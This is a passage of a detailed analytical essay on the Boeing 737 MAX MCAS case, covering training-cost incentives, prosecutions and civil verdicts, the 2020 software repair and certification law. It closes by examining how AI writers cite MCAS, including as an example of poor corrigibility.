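The 10-hour limit was also stricter than the 16-hour goal that Boeing's programme leaders set. A 12-hour computer course would have met that goal but still required Boeing to pay part of Southwest's costs. The FAA's estimate of about two hours removed that risk.

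### What Boeing saved across all its customers

Prosecutors calculated that Boeing saved $243.6 million because the FAA did not require training in full-flight simulators. They set the company's 2021 fine at the same amount, as City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* reports. In 2014, Forkner had guessed "tens of millions of dollars". The prosecutors' figure is probably more reliable, because Boeing accepted it and Forkner, a pilot, was not responsible for the airline contracts. But it comes from a negotiated settlement, and Boeing had good reason to prefer a low number.

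Leverkuhn and Teal denied that money was the reason for avoiding simulator training. Teal told congressional staff that the cost of the training was minor and that the goal was "a safety conversation". Both men said that they knew little about the Southwest contract and that aircraft which handle alike are safer for pilots who switch between them. Their safety argument is reasonable for handling, but it does not explain why pilots should know less about how the aircraft might fail. Leverkuhn accepted that a stricter training requirement would have delayed the MAX's entry into service and that Boeing would have had to compensate airlines "in some manner".

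Boeing's potential loss of sales is harder to estimate. A Boeing employee warned in March 2014 that more training would have "very severe consequences" for the programme, and in November 2015 Forkner called it a "planet-killer". Both were writing about other features of the aircraft, and both probably exaggerated. For an airline with only 737s, switching to Airbus would have required far more training than one MAX session, so it had more reason to demand a discount than to leave Boeing. The risk was greater with airlines that already flew both Boeing and Airbus aircraft, such as American.

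The $243.6 million also overstates what Boeing gained from saying little about MCAS. In May 2015 the FAA group that set pilot training listed six MAX systems that might require simulator or other extra training, and MCAS was not among them. Boeing eventually satisfied the group about all six. If the group had known about the stronger version of MCAS, it might have required simulator training or accepted a few pages in the manual. Boeing's expected gain from silence was therefore the cost of a simulator requirement multiplied by the chance that the group would have imposed one.

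The FAA's decision bound only American airlines, so Boeing had to persuade the others separately. In March 2017 Forkner told a sales director that Boeing would confront any regulator that tried to require a simulator. That June he complained to a colleague that Lion Air "might need a sim to fly the MAX", and called the airline's staff idiots. He later boasted that such calls saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. A simulator course would not necessarily have saved Lion Air flight 610, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the training material and the airline's instructors would not have known to teach it.

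### What the crashes cost Boeing

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. During that time, Boeing could not deliver aircraft to most customers, and airlines that already had the MAX wanted compensation for cancelled flights. Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement* reports that Boeing estimated its MAX-related expenses at more than $20 billion and lost market share to Airbus as sales faltered.

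That is about 80 times what the prosecutors said Boeing had saved. Even if three-quarters of the expenses had some other cause, the remainder would be about 20 times the saving. Boeing paid Southwest $828 million in cash over the grounding, according to BloombergQuint's *Boeing Climbs as Southwest Places Big Order for Smallest Max*, and also gave it credits towards later deliveries. The cash alone was almost three times what the $1 million clause would have cost on all the aircraft Southwest had received or firmly ordered by October 2019.

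Lost orders and market share are much harder to attribute to MCAS. The pandemic sharply reduced air travel from about March 2020, overlapping with the last eight months of the grounding. An airline that cancelled a MAX order that summer may have done so because the aircraft was late, because the airline had too few passengers, or both. The pandemic also hurt Airbus's customers, so comparing the two manufacturers would remove some of its effect, but not all, because they sold different mixes of aircraft to different airlines.

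Boeing's share price has the same problem over long periods. Economists try to avoid it with an event study, which compares a share's movement in the few days around an event with the movement predicted from the wider market. The days after the Ethiopian crash are the best window for the MAX, because they came a year before the pandemic and almost five years before Boeing's next crisis, over the quality of its production. But even if no other events affected the result, the study would measure investors' reaction to the whole disaster and could not separate the single-sensor design from the decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Investors also did not yet know how long the grounding would last.

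The same difficulty applies to the $20 billion. If Boeing had described MCAS fully to pilots but kept it dependent on one vane, an aircraft might still have crashed, and regulators would probably still have grounded the fleet. Concealment therefore caused only part of the loss, and the accounts do not show how much.

### The fraud case from 2021 to 2024

The criminal case against Boeing lasted more than five years and ended without a trial or a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The settlement of just over $2.5 billion included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a fine of $243.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

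The fine was less than a tenth of the total. The airlines' share included money Boeing had already paid them, according to The Business Standard's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe*, so the settlement added less than $2.5 billion to Boeing's costs. Prosecutors placed the fine at the low end of the sentencing guidelines. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that loses the gain only when it is caught still comes out ahead on average. Compensation to families and airlines made this settlement more expensive than such a fine, but they could have claimed compensation without a criminal case.

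The families objected that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting them. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas overseeing the case, ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the people on board, which made them crime victims under American law. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, an article in Reason by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell. The evidence from simulators does not support that much certainty. O'Connor was deciding who had rights under a particular statute, and neither side had tested crews with and without the training.

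Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, although it had admitted the conspiracy two years earlier. O'Connor decided he had no power to give the families a remedy. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed that a judge could not rewrite the agreement. It rejected the families' petitions for the time being but told the lower court to respect their rights at every later stage.

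Boeing was two days from the end of the three-year agreement when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. That May, prosecutors found that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that they gave Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and going to trial. In July the company agreed to plead guilty and pay a second fine of $243.6 million. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December because he did not think it served the public interest.

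### The agreement of 2025 and the appeals

On 29 May 2025 the two sides signed an agreement under which prosecutors would drop the charge. Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, includes the text. Its main financial terms were:

| Term | Amount | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Total criminal fine | $487.2 million | $243.6 million, because Boeing had paid the other half in 2021 |
| Compensation for families | $444.5 million | All of it, in addition to the 2021 fund |
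| Spending on compliance, safety and quality | $455 million | Boeing had to spend this on its own programmes |

Two-fifths of the $1.1 billion total usually given in press reports was money Boeing would spend on itself. The families' fund came to about $1.3 million for each of the 346 people on board. Boeing also had to hire an independent compliance consultant for two years and arrange a meeting between its directors and the families. Boeing again admitted that the agreed facts amounted to a crime.

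The total fine was the maximum the law allowed and exactly twice the amount Boeing had saved. That is a better deterrent than the original fine, because a company facing it would expect to lose money if it thought its chance of getting caught was above one-half. But the second half of the fine resulted as much from the broken agreement as from MCAS, and Boeing would have paid only the first half if it had run a better compliance programme between 2021 and 2024.

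O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, he found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and that he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with them about the public interest. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, and Forkner's acquittal made that risk credible. But Boeing, unlike Forkner, had admitted the offence, and in writing, which should have made the case against it much easier to win.

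Some of the families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously ruled against them. The judges held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the duty to consult them about the new agreement. Cassell complained that the same court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and now found it too late. He has a point, because the families never received a remedy for the lack of consultation in 2021, even though O'Connor had found that it violated their rights. However, Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 agreement and that dozens more did not oppose it.

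The Fifth Circuit then refused to rehear the case. Curley (2026) reported on 26 May that the court said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal.

### The civil trials

Boeing settled almost all the families' lawsuits confidentially, so the public does not know how much it paid. The first case to reach a jury was in November 2025, more than six years after the Ethiopian crash. Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars* lists the three verdicts so far, all for people who died on flight 302:

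| Date | Family of | Award |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A passenger whose husband sued | $28.45 million |
| May 2026 | A 24-year-old American woman | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | An Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations | $29 million |

A federal jury in Illinois returned the August verdict, according to Wood (2026) in *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen* reports that two suits over the Ethiopian crash remained open after the verdict. Boeing had settled the last suit over the Lion Air crash in February.

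At the May trial, Boeing's lawyer agreed that the family deserved substantial compensation and disputed only the amount. Jurors in such a trial set that amount without deciding whether Boeing hid MCAS, so the verdicts add little to the evidence about concealment.

The three awards, which average about $36 million, give a rough idea of what the deaths might have cost Boeing in court. If every family had won that much, the total would have been over $12 billion, compared with the $944.5 million in the two funds that prosecutors negotiated. Three cases are a poor basis for an average, and the private settlements would have added to the families' compensation. Still, the difference suggests that the criminal settlements alone provided far less for the deaths than an American jury might have awarded.

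### Whether the losses punished concealment

One could read these figures as evidence that the market punishes companies that hide automation. Boeing lost many times what it had saved, so executives at other companies would have good reason to spend a few hundred million dollars on openness.

The timing of the losses is evidence against the idea that customers were punishing Boeing for the omission itself. Airlines flew the MAX for 17 months before the first crash while their pilots knew nothing about MCAS, and Boeing faced no penalty. After Boeing told airlines about the software, the fleet kept flying for another four months, until the second crash. Boeing's heaviest costs began after governments grounded the plane, not when customers learned of the omission.

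The market did play a part, because airlines demanded compensation and Boeing's sales suffered. This is evidence that crashes are expensive for the manufacturer, which everyone in the industry already knew. But a manufacturer whose hidden automation never causes an accident would not have these losses.

A more pessimistic interpretation is that Boeing was punished too late and suffered little lasting damage. The punishment came only after 346 people had died, and airlines kept buying the aircraft. In March 2021, four months after American regulators let the MAX fly again, Southwest ordered 100 more and took options on another 155. It raised its order by a further 108 in October 2023, according to Boeing and Southwest Airlines' *Supplemental Agreement No. 20* (2023). When the FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, more than 30 customers had ordered 1,555 of them, which Centre for Aviation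 puts at over 30 percent of the MAX order book.

Those orders are weaker evidence that airlines forgave Boeing than they look, because the airlines were buying a repaired aircraft with two-sensor software and simulator training. BloombergQuint also reported signs of heavy discounts in Southwest's 2021 order, so Boeing may have kept some customers by accepting less profit.

Southwest would also have found it difficult and expensive to leave Boeing. It had looked at alternatives for replacing its smaller 737s and stayed with Boeing to keep what ASDNews' *Southwest Airlines Orders 100 Boeing 737 MAX Jets, Plus 155* (2021) calls "the operational efficiencies of an all-Boeing 737 fleet". The common pilot pool, which had given Boeing a reason to avoid new training, helped protect it after the crashes from losing the customer that valued that pool most.

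The pessimistic interpretation therefore fits the evidence on deterrence better, although it understates how much Boeing lost. The $20 billion loss was severe, but it matters more whether anyone choosing what to tell the FAA would have expected it.

### How silence could look cheap in 2013

The published notes of the June 2013 meeting about how to describe MCAS contain no estimate of the cost of an accident. But a simple calculation shows how someone who considered an accident could still have preferred to say little about MCAS.

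Silence looks cheaper when

N × d × L < q × S

S is what Boeing saves by avoiding simulator training, and q is the chance that being open about MCAS would have led the FAA to require that training. N is the number of false activations over the life of the fleet, and d is the added chance, in each one, that the crew loses the aircraft because nobody told them about MCAS. L is what an accident costs Boeing.

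For S, take the prosecutors' $243.6 million. The other values are assumptions:

- The chance of a simulator requirement, q, is one-half. The expected saving is then about $122 million.
- Airlines fly 3,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours a year over ten years, which makes 90 million flight hours.
- False activations happen once in 10 million hours, the limit for a failure that Boeing rated hazardous. N is therefore 9.

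The table gives the expected cost of not telling pilots about MCAS, N × d × L, for two sizes of loss. The smaller loss is a guess at what a single crash might cost a manufacturer if regulators did not ground the fleet.

| Extra chance of a crash per false activation | If an accident costs $1 billion | If it costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.09 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9 million | $180 million |
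| 1 in 100 | $90 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $900 million | $18 billion |

In the first three rows, someone who expected a $1 billion loss would have favoured not telling pilots. Even someone who expected a $20 billion loss would have favoured it if the extra risk per activation was below about 1 in 1,500.

In 2013, it was not absurd to believe the risk was that low. The first version of MCAS was much weaker, and Boeing assumed that trained crews could stop a false activation whether or not they had heard of the system. On that assumption, d is close to zero and almost any saving justifies not telling pilots about it.

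The March 2016 redesign increased both N and d, so a calculation that was defensible in 2013 needed revising. In service, three flights had false activations in less than five months, far above the assumed rate, and two of them crashed.

The formula counts only Boeing's costs, so it also leaves out passengers and their families, who bore the worst of the loss. The programme's leaders could expect credit for Level B as soon as the FAA approved it, while an accident might come years later or never. Teal left his post in March 2017 and Leverkuhn in April 2018, both before the first crash.

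Larger penalties would have done little to change a decision made on these assumptions. Doubling L doubles the expected cost of silence, but if d is 1 in 100,000, that cost is still under $4 million, compared with a saving of $122 million. To reach a different decision, Boeing would have had to question its estimate of d.

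## What the repaired MAX and other aircraft show by comparison

The FAA (2020) required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, a safe flight should not depend on the crew completing an emergency procedure in time. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, the aircraft's safety therefore no longer depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to unwanted trim within four seconds. MCAS remained because the MAX still did not meet the rules on control forces without it and Boeing had not proposed a replacement.

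### How Boeing changed MCAS

| | Original MCAS | Repaired MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack readings | One vane | Both vanes, which the software compares |
| Trigger | The angle is above the threshold | The angle rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand |
| When the pilot uses the thumb switch | MCAS resets and can make another full movement | MCAS pauses and can make only the rest of its first movement |
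| Total movement in one high-angle event | No limit | 2.5 degrees at most |
| Control column | Pilots could lose the ability to hold the nose up | MCAS shuts down while the column can still hold level flight |

Each of the aircraft's two flight-control computers now receives both angle-of-attack readings. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the comparison would have caught both faults. Boeing could not set the limit much closer to zero, because the sensors have tolerances and the air can briefly meet the two sides of the nose at different angles.

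For smaller differences, the software takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the right vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the left one swings between 3 and 7. If the previous result was 4, the middle value is 4 each time, so the swings don't affect MCAS.

The same method gives some protection against a steady error. If the left vane reads 5 degrees too high and the aircraft's real angle of attack is increasing, the previous result is the lowest of the three numbers and the right vane's accurate reading is in the middle. MCAS therefore doesn't activate early. When the angle decreases, the result lags behind the accurate reading, so MCAS may reset late.

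Comparing two vanes can't reveal an error that they share. The repaired MCAS also still relies on a single vane in one case, when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one movement.

The new trigger might have prevented the false activations even without a second vane. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS activated as soon as the flaps had retracted, so the false reading must already have been above the threshold. The repaired software would have activated MCAS only after the reading fell below the threshold and rose again, which was unlikely with a vane whose error was a constant 21 degrees. The Ethiopian aircraft's vane also jumped to its false reading before MCAS could operate.

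Pilots who tap the trim switch no longer make matters worse, because the total stays within 2.5 degrees however often they use it.

Boeing changed the software so that a crew can hold level flight by pulling the control column, without touching the thumb switch or the cutout switches. Pulling the column still does not stop MCAS, but the software now compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and shuts down MCAS and Speed Trim before the difference becomes too large for the column to overcome.

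### Faults that nobody had been looking for

When the FAA and Boeing reviewed the whole trim system, they found a rare failure inside a flight-control computer, which a fault in a single integrated circuit could cause. This failure could also move the stabilizer and would have required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor between the two computers that detects and stops erroneous trim commands. Boeing also found that the stabilizer trim wiring did not meet the rules on separation, and moved or replaced wires in several parts of the aircraft.

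Neither fault had contributed to the crashes. Both were found during a review in which the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings for the new MCAS. It had delegated most of the original MAX's certification plans to Boeing. More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full-time on the repaired aircraft, for over 60,000 hours in all.

This is good evidence that closer scrutiny finds more faults, but weaker evidence that the FAA could have found these faults in 2016. No regulator can put that much work into every function of every aircraft, and by 2019 the FAA knew which system to examine.

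### What pilots now have to learn

Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, including those for a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed, conflicting readings from the angle-of-attack vanes, and a stabilizer too far out of trim to correct. The procedures are in the airplane flight manual, which the FAA must approve. Putting them there closes part of the gap that had let Boeing change procedures without certification oversight.

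American airlines also had to train their pilots before they could fly the repaired MAX. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, the courses had to cover how MCAS works and include simulator sessions on its failures. The FAA published the detailed requirements in a new version of its training report. Forkner had asked the agency to delete MCAS from an earlier version. The FAA also recommended that foreign regulators require at least the same training.

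Aviation authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the training course at London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020, before its approval, and found it acceptable. The FAA's summary gives no error rates to compare with the mistakes crews made in December 2019, so it is hard to tell how much the training had improved.

It is also hard to tell how much the new openness contributes to safety, because Boeing changed the software, procedures and training together. Knowing about MCAS probably matters less on the repaired aircraft than on the original, because even a pilot who has never heard of the repaired MCAS should be able to hold the nose up after a false activation.

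The new courses also do not prove that Boeing has become more willing to disclose information when doing so costs it money. Once regulators required simulator sessions, Boeing no longer risked losing Level B training by naming MCAS in the manual.

### How much the safety record can prove

The MAX has had other serious problems since 2020. Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) lists the cabin panel that blew out in January 2024, a fault in the engine anti-ice system and a fault in the navigation software. None of these involved MCAS.

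Even with no false activations, it would take years of flying to show that they are rare enough. If an event has not happened in N flight hours, we can be 95 percent confident only that its rate is below about 3 divided by N per hour. To show that false activations happen less than once in 10 million hours, the limit for a failure rated hazardous, airlines would need to fly 30 million hours without one. A fleet of 1,500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take nearly seven years to fly that many hours.

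When a vane fails in flight, the software should switch off MCAS and the crew should land without difficulty. The number of such flights and their outcomes would be better evidence of whether the repair works than total hours flown.

### What a failed vane can still do

The 2020 software stops MCAS from acting on one bad vane, but the vane's data also affects the airspeed and altitude displays and the stick shaker. A crew with the same faulty sensor as flight 610 could therefore still face a false stall warning and conflicting instruments, though without the repeated nose-down trim. Boeing had left these alerts out of its simulator tests before the crashes.

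Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a further change, first fitted to the MAX 10, that deals with the vane itself. Its engineers started from the fact that a working vane behaves predictably at certain points in a flight. They wrote five checks, of which the company describes three:

- As the aircraft lifts off, both vanes should briefly swing to a high reading.
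- Once it has gained enough speed, they should settle near zero.
- If a bird hits a vane, it may swing to a very high reading and stop drawing the current that keeps it free of ice.

When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value to keep the error from spreading to other systems. The pilots see the message "AOA FAIL" and which side the faulty vane is on. At present they have to run through what Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737 calls "an extensive checklist".

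The sensor faults in both crashes look like ones these checks should catch. The Lion Air sensor would not have settled near zero, and the Ethiopian vane jumped to 74.5 degrees just after lift-off. Unlike a comparison of the two vanes, the new checks can also identify which one is wrong.

If a fault gets past these safeguards, the pilots can pull a new switch to silence the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had required a way to do this in 2020 because it thought the noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to fly safely.

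Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and the MAX for failed vanes and reported that the new checks would have caught every case. That is encouraging, but Boeing does not give the number of failures or the number of false alarms on healthy vanes. The result is also weaker evidence if the engineers used some of the same failures to design the checks. A better test would use failures they had not seen.

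### What the 2020 Act makes a manufacturer disclose

Section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, concerns what manufacturers have to tell the FAA about new and amended airliner designs. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out parts of the section, summarizes five categories of information. Four of them closely match the history of MCAS.

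| What the manufacturer must disclose | The equivalent for MCAS |
|---|---|
| How a system works and how it can fail, if it can act on the controls or change the flight path or airspeed without a pilot's command | MCAS itself |
| The same for the autopilot and automatic throttle, and how they show pilots which mode they are in | None |
| Failures or conditions that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | The 2012 simulator result and the later warnings about slow reactions |
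| Poor handling that would break the rules without corrective software | The column that went light at high angles of attack |
| Safety assessments of automatic control systems and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | The missing assessment of the low-speed version |

The first category is the most valuable because it does not depend on the manufacturer's opinion of whether a system matters. Boeing's staff could sincerely think that a false activation of MCAS would be easy to handle, and so leave it out of a list of dangerous failures, but they could not deny that MCAS moved the stabilizer without a pilot's command.

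The information must reach the FAA even if the agency has delegated the certification work to the company's employees. The manufacturer also has to report new discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what it has already submitted. The FAA must set points during certification at which someone checks whether a changed system has become novel or unusual. If these duties had applied in March 2016, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the stronger MCAS while the agency could still influence the design.

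Counsel Stack's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* reproduces a related provision, which requires anyone amending an airliner's certificate to list at the outset, in one document, "all new systems and intended changes to existing systems then known to such applicant". This provision would have helped less, because Boeing's paper of June 2012 had done something close to this almost four years before Boeing gave MCAS the power that made it dangerous.

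The five categories also leave a gap because they govern what Boeing tells the FAA but not what either tells pilots. Some FAA certification staff knew about low-speed MCAS in 2016, but the pilots still did not hear of it. The Act addresses this indirectly. When a manufacturer applies for an airliner's type certificate, the FAA must convene a team with expertise in fields including flight controls, software, human factors and pilot training. This makes it less likely that the people who decide on training will learn of a change after everyone else.

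It is less clear how strictly the FAA will apply the Act. The agency expected its proposed rule to cost manufacturers little, because the new duties largely matched existing practice. But MCAS had been approved under that practice. The FAA issued an interim policy in November 2023, followed by a notice on the same duty, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (March 2026).

### The bargain over the last two variants

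The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting certification when the Act passed, so another of its provisions also applied to them. After December 2022, the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The agency had exempted the original MAX from this requirement because of the cost of meeting it.

In May 2022 Boeing's chief safety officer, Mike Delaney, announced that the company would not fit the new warning system to the MAX 10. Boeing disputed that the system would make the aircraft safer. Up in the Sky's *Geen nieuw waarschuwingssyteem voor Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2022) explains that fitting it to a design as old as the 737 would have meant rebuilding the whole cockpit.

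In December 2022, Congress waived the deadline for the two variants on condition that the rest of the fleet also get Boeing's later safety improvements, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The general requirement for modern alerts now applies only to designs for which the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020.

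FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the conditions. Every MAX needs the enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or an equivalent. Both deadlines run from the certification of the MAX 10, which the FAA granted on 20 October 2026:

- From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a new MAX of any variant without these changes.
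- From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them.

The second deadline falls 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Congress tied it to the MAX 10's certification, so every delay in certifying that model also postpones the upgrade for aircraft already carrying passengers.

On balance, the compromise was defensible. A modern alerting system on only the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would not have helped the aircraft already in service, while the retrofit addresses the specific fault behind both crashes on all of them. But a central alerting system helps crews with many kinds of fault, and the next accident may begin with a sensor that the check on two vanes does not cover.

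The Act seems to have changed how the FAA examined the aircraft. For the MAX 7, which it certified in August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Boeing also had to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. According to Centre for Aviation, the MAX 10 then became the first airliner certified under the Act in full. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports almost 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours.

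One aircraft is not enough to judge the law by, particularly this one. After two crashes and a cabin blowout, the FAA would have examined any new MAX closely even without a statute.

### A fault that an airline reported in 2024

In 2026, a fault in the MAX's navigation software gave a better idea of how Boeing handles bad news when nobody has died. The fault affects vertical navigation, which guides an aircraft to planned altitudes along its route. If the pilots abandon a landing and then change the programmed route, vertical navigation can disconnect and leave the autopilot in a simpler mode. The crew must then carry out extra steps on their next approach, close to the ground and often in bad weather.

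CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* gives most of the chronology:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | An airline tells Boeing about the fault |
| February 2025 | Boeing decides that it is not a safety issue |
| Earlier in 2026 | More information from airlines leads Boeing to convene a formal safety review |
| Late August 2026 | Boeing notifies all 737 operators |
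| September 2026 | Boeing sends the review's findings to the FAA |
| 2 October 2026 | The FAA finds no safety issue |
| 20 October 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 10 without requiring a correction first |

American Machinist dates the discovery to August 2026, but that seems to be when Boeing told its customers. The Brussels Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, also places the first warning in November 2024. If that is right, Boeing took about 21 months to tell all the airlines.

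The FAA had good reasons to treat this fault as minor. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports the agency's finding that pilots remain in control when the fault occurs. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* adds that the FAA described the cockpit indications as "clear and unambiguous". The autopilot keeps working, and Boeing said pilots are trained to land without the function. With MCAS, by contrast, pilots had to identify a system they had never heard of while it was pushing the nose down.

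Even so, Southwest and United told Boeing that they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software and asked for the previous version. An airline source asked CBS News, "How busy do you want your crew to be?" Airlines can weigh that question differently from a manufacturer or a regulator, but only if they know about the fault.

Boeing's handling of the navigation fault resembles its silence about the "AOA DISAGREE" alert. In both cases, the company decided on its own that the people using the aircraft could wait. The correction was originally due in 2028, but Boeing has said it is trying to deliver it sooner.

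The outcome was better this time. Boeing reopened its first decision when airlines sent more information, and it told operators and the FAA before any accident. It did so when the MAX 10 was close to certification and the news was most likely to be expensive. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said publicly that he would delay the aircraft until the agency was satisfied. A company bent on concealment would have stayed quiet for two more months. The long delay before August 2026 looks more like slow handling of a fault Boeing had already classed as minor, although the approaching certification gave it little reason to hurry.

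### Separating incentives from design errors

Boeing's military tanker offers the closest comparison with the original MCAS, because the same company built a similar function for a different customer. The tanker's version used at least two vanes, so Boeing knew before the two MAX crashes that such a function could have a second source of data. But the tanker's version worked only at high speed, and Boeing may have regarded the early MAX version as less of a risk than it later became.

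Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training does not explain very well why MCAS relied on a single vane. When the repaired software detects that the vanes disagree, it turns on the Speed Trim failure light, which the MAX already had and which requires no action from the crew. Boeing could probably have added the comparison in 2016 without giving pilots anything new to practise. A wish to save time or engineering work, or a misjudgement of the risk, would explain the choice at least as well.

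The omission from the manual is different, because Boeing employees recorded their worry about training costs. A manufacturer can make an ordinary engineering mistake and also have a commercial reason to say little about the system that contains it. Saying little makes the mistake harder for others to discover, even if the commercial motive did not cause the mistake.

Pilots also struggle with automation that was not hidden from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* notes that automated flight systems have generally been seen as good for safety, but that their growing complexity has sometimes confused pilots and led them to put aircraft in danger. Pilot confusion in an accident is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the automation was concealed.

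The aircraft compared here are too few, and differ in too many ways, to measure how strongly commercial incentives affect disclosure. They also came to public attention because something had gone wrong. If Boeing left other systems out of its manuals for the same reason and those systems never failed, the omissions would not appear in any comparison based on accidents.

Boeing's list of 201 differences between the MAX and the 737 NG would be a better place to look. An investigator could note which differences appeared in the pilots' manuals, and ask specialists who did not know which ones had appeared to rate how useful each was to a pilot and how much training it might have required. If Boeing had left out differences that required a lot of training more often than equally useful ones that required little, that would be evidence that an incentive influenced what it left out across the whole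 aircraft. If it had left out both kinds equally often, MCAS would look more like an exception.

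## What writers on AI have drawn from the case

People who write about artificial intelligence often cite the MAX crashes, although MCAS was ordinary flight-control code that followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. A public catalogue of AI harms lists the crashes as an incident and files articles such as AI Incident Database's *AI Safety, Leaking Abstractions and Boeing’s 737 Max 8* (2019) under it. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, an online discussion of whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 100 people by 2032, one participant suggested MCAS as a possible example and asked how much "AI" it would need to count.

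Whether MCAS is called AI matters only to some of the arguments. Because MCAS was fixed code, the case can't support points about how AI systems learn, but points about who supervises automation and what they know about it can still apply to AI.

### Whether the crews could override MCAS

Several of these writers mistakenly say that the pilots could not override MCAS. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, write that the pilots of both flights "were unable to override the system before impact". Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, writes that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override".

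The crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS with the thumb switch more than 20 times. Embedded Artistry's *What can software organizations learn from the Boeing 737 MAX saga*, an article for programmers that uses the preliminary Indonesian report, describes the nose going down and the pilots bringing it back up 21 times. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabilizer, and the crew of flight 043 did the same and landed.

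*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer when it refers to repeated nose-down trim that the crews "could not overcome". The Ethiopian pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand once they had cut power to the electric trim. But the first officer of flight 610 could probably have reversed much of the trim by holding the thumb switch for longer.

Pilots could stop MCAS, so it matters whether Boeing told them about it and whether they knew when and how to stop it.

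### MCAS as a failure of corrigibility

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates, or preferably assists, people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Some writers on AI safety have used MCAS as an example of a system without this property. They compare it with a car's cruise control, which disengages when the driver touches the brake. Pulling back on the column did not disengage MCAS, which pushed the nose down again.

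MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off. To stop it for good, pilots had to use the cutout switches, which 737 pilots had learned to use for a runaway stabilizer. One version of this argument, that the pilots had to disengage the autopilot and that their training did not cover this, therefore has the remedy backwards.

MCAS was only partly corrigible. The crew could stop it for good with the cutout switches or pause it with the thumb switch, but moving the control column did not stop it. The pause was misleading, because each use of the thumb switch also allowed MCAS to make another full movement of the stabilizer.

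The comparison is weaker for the problem that made AI researchers interested in corrigibility, which is that a system with a goal might resist being switched off because it could not then achieve the goal. MCAS could not protect itself, and Boeing's programmers were able to rewrite it. Those who make the comparison concede that the definition of corrigibility refers to a system's programmers, not its users, and that MCAS would not have blocked an update.

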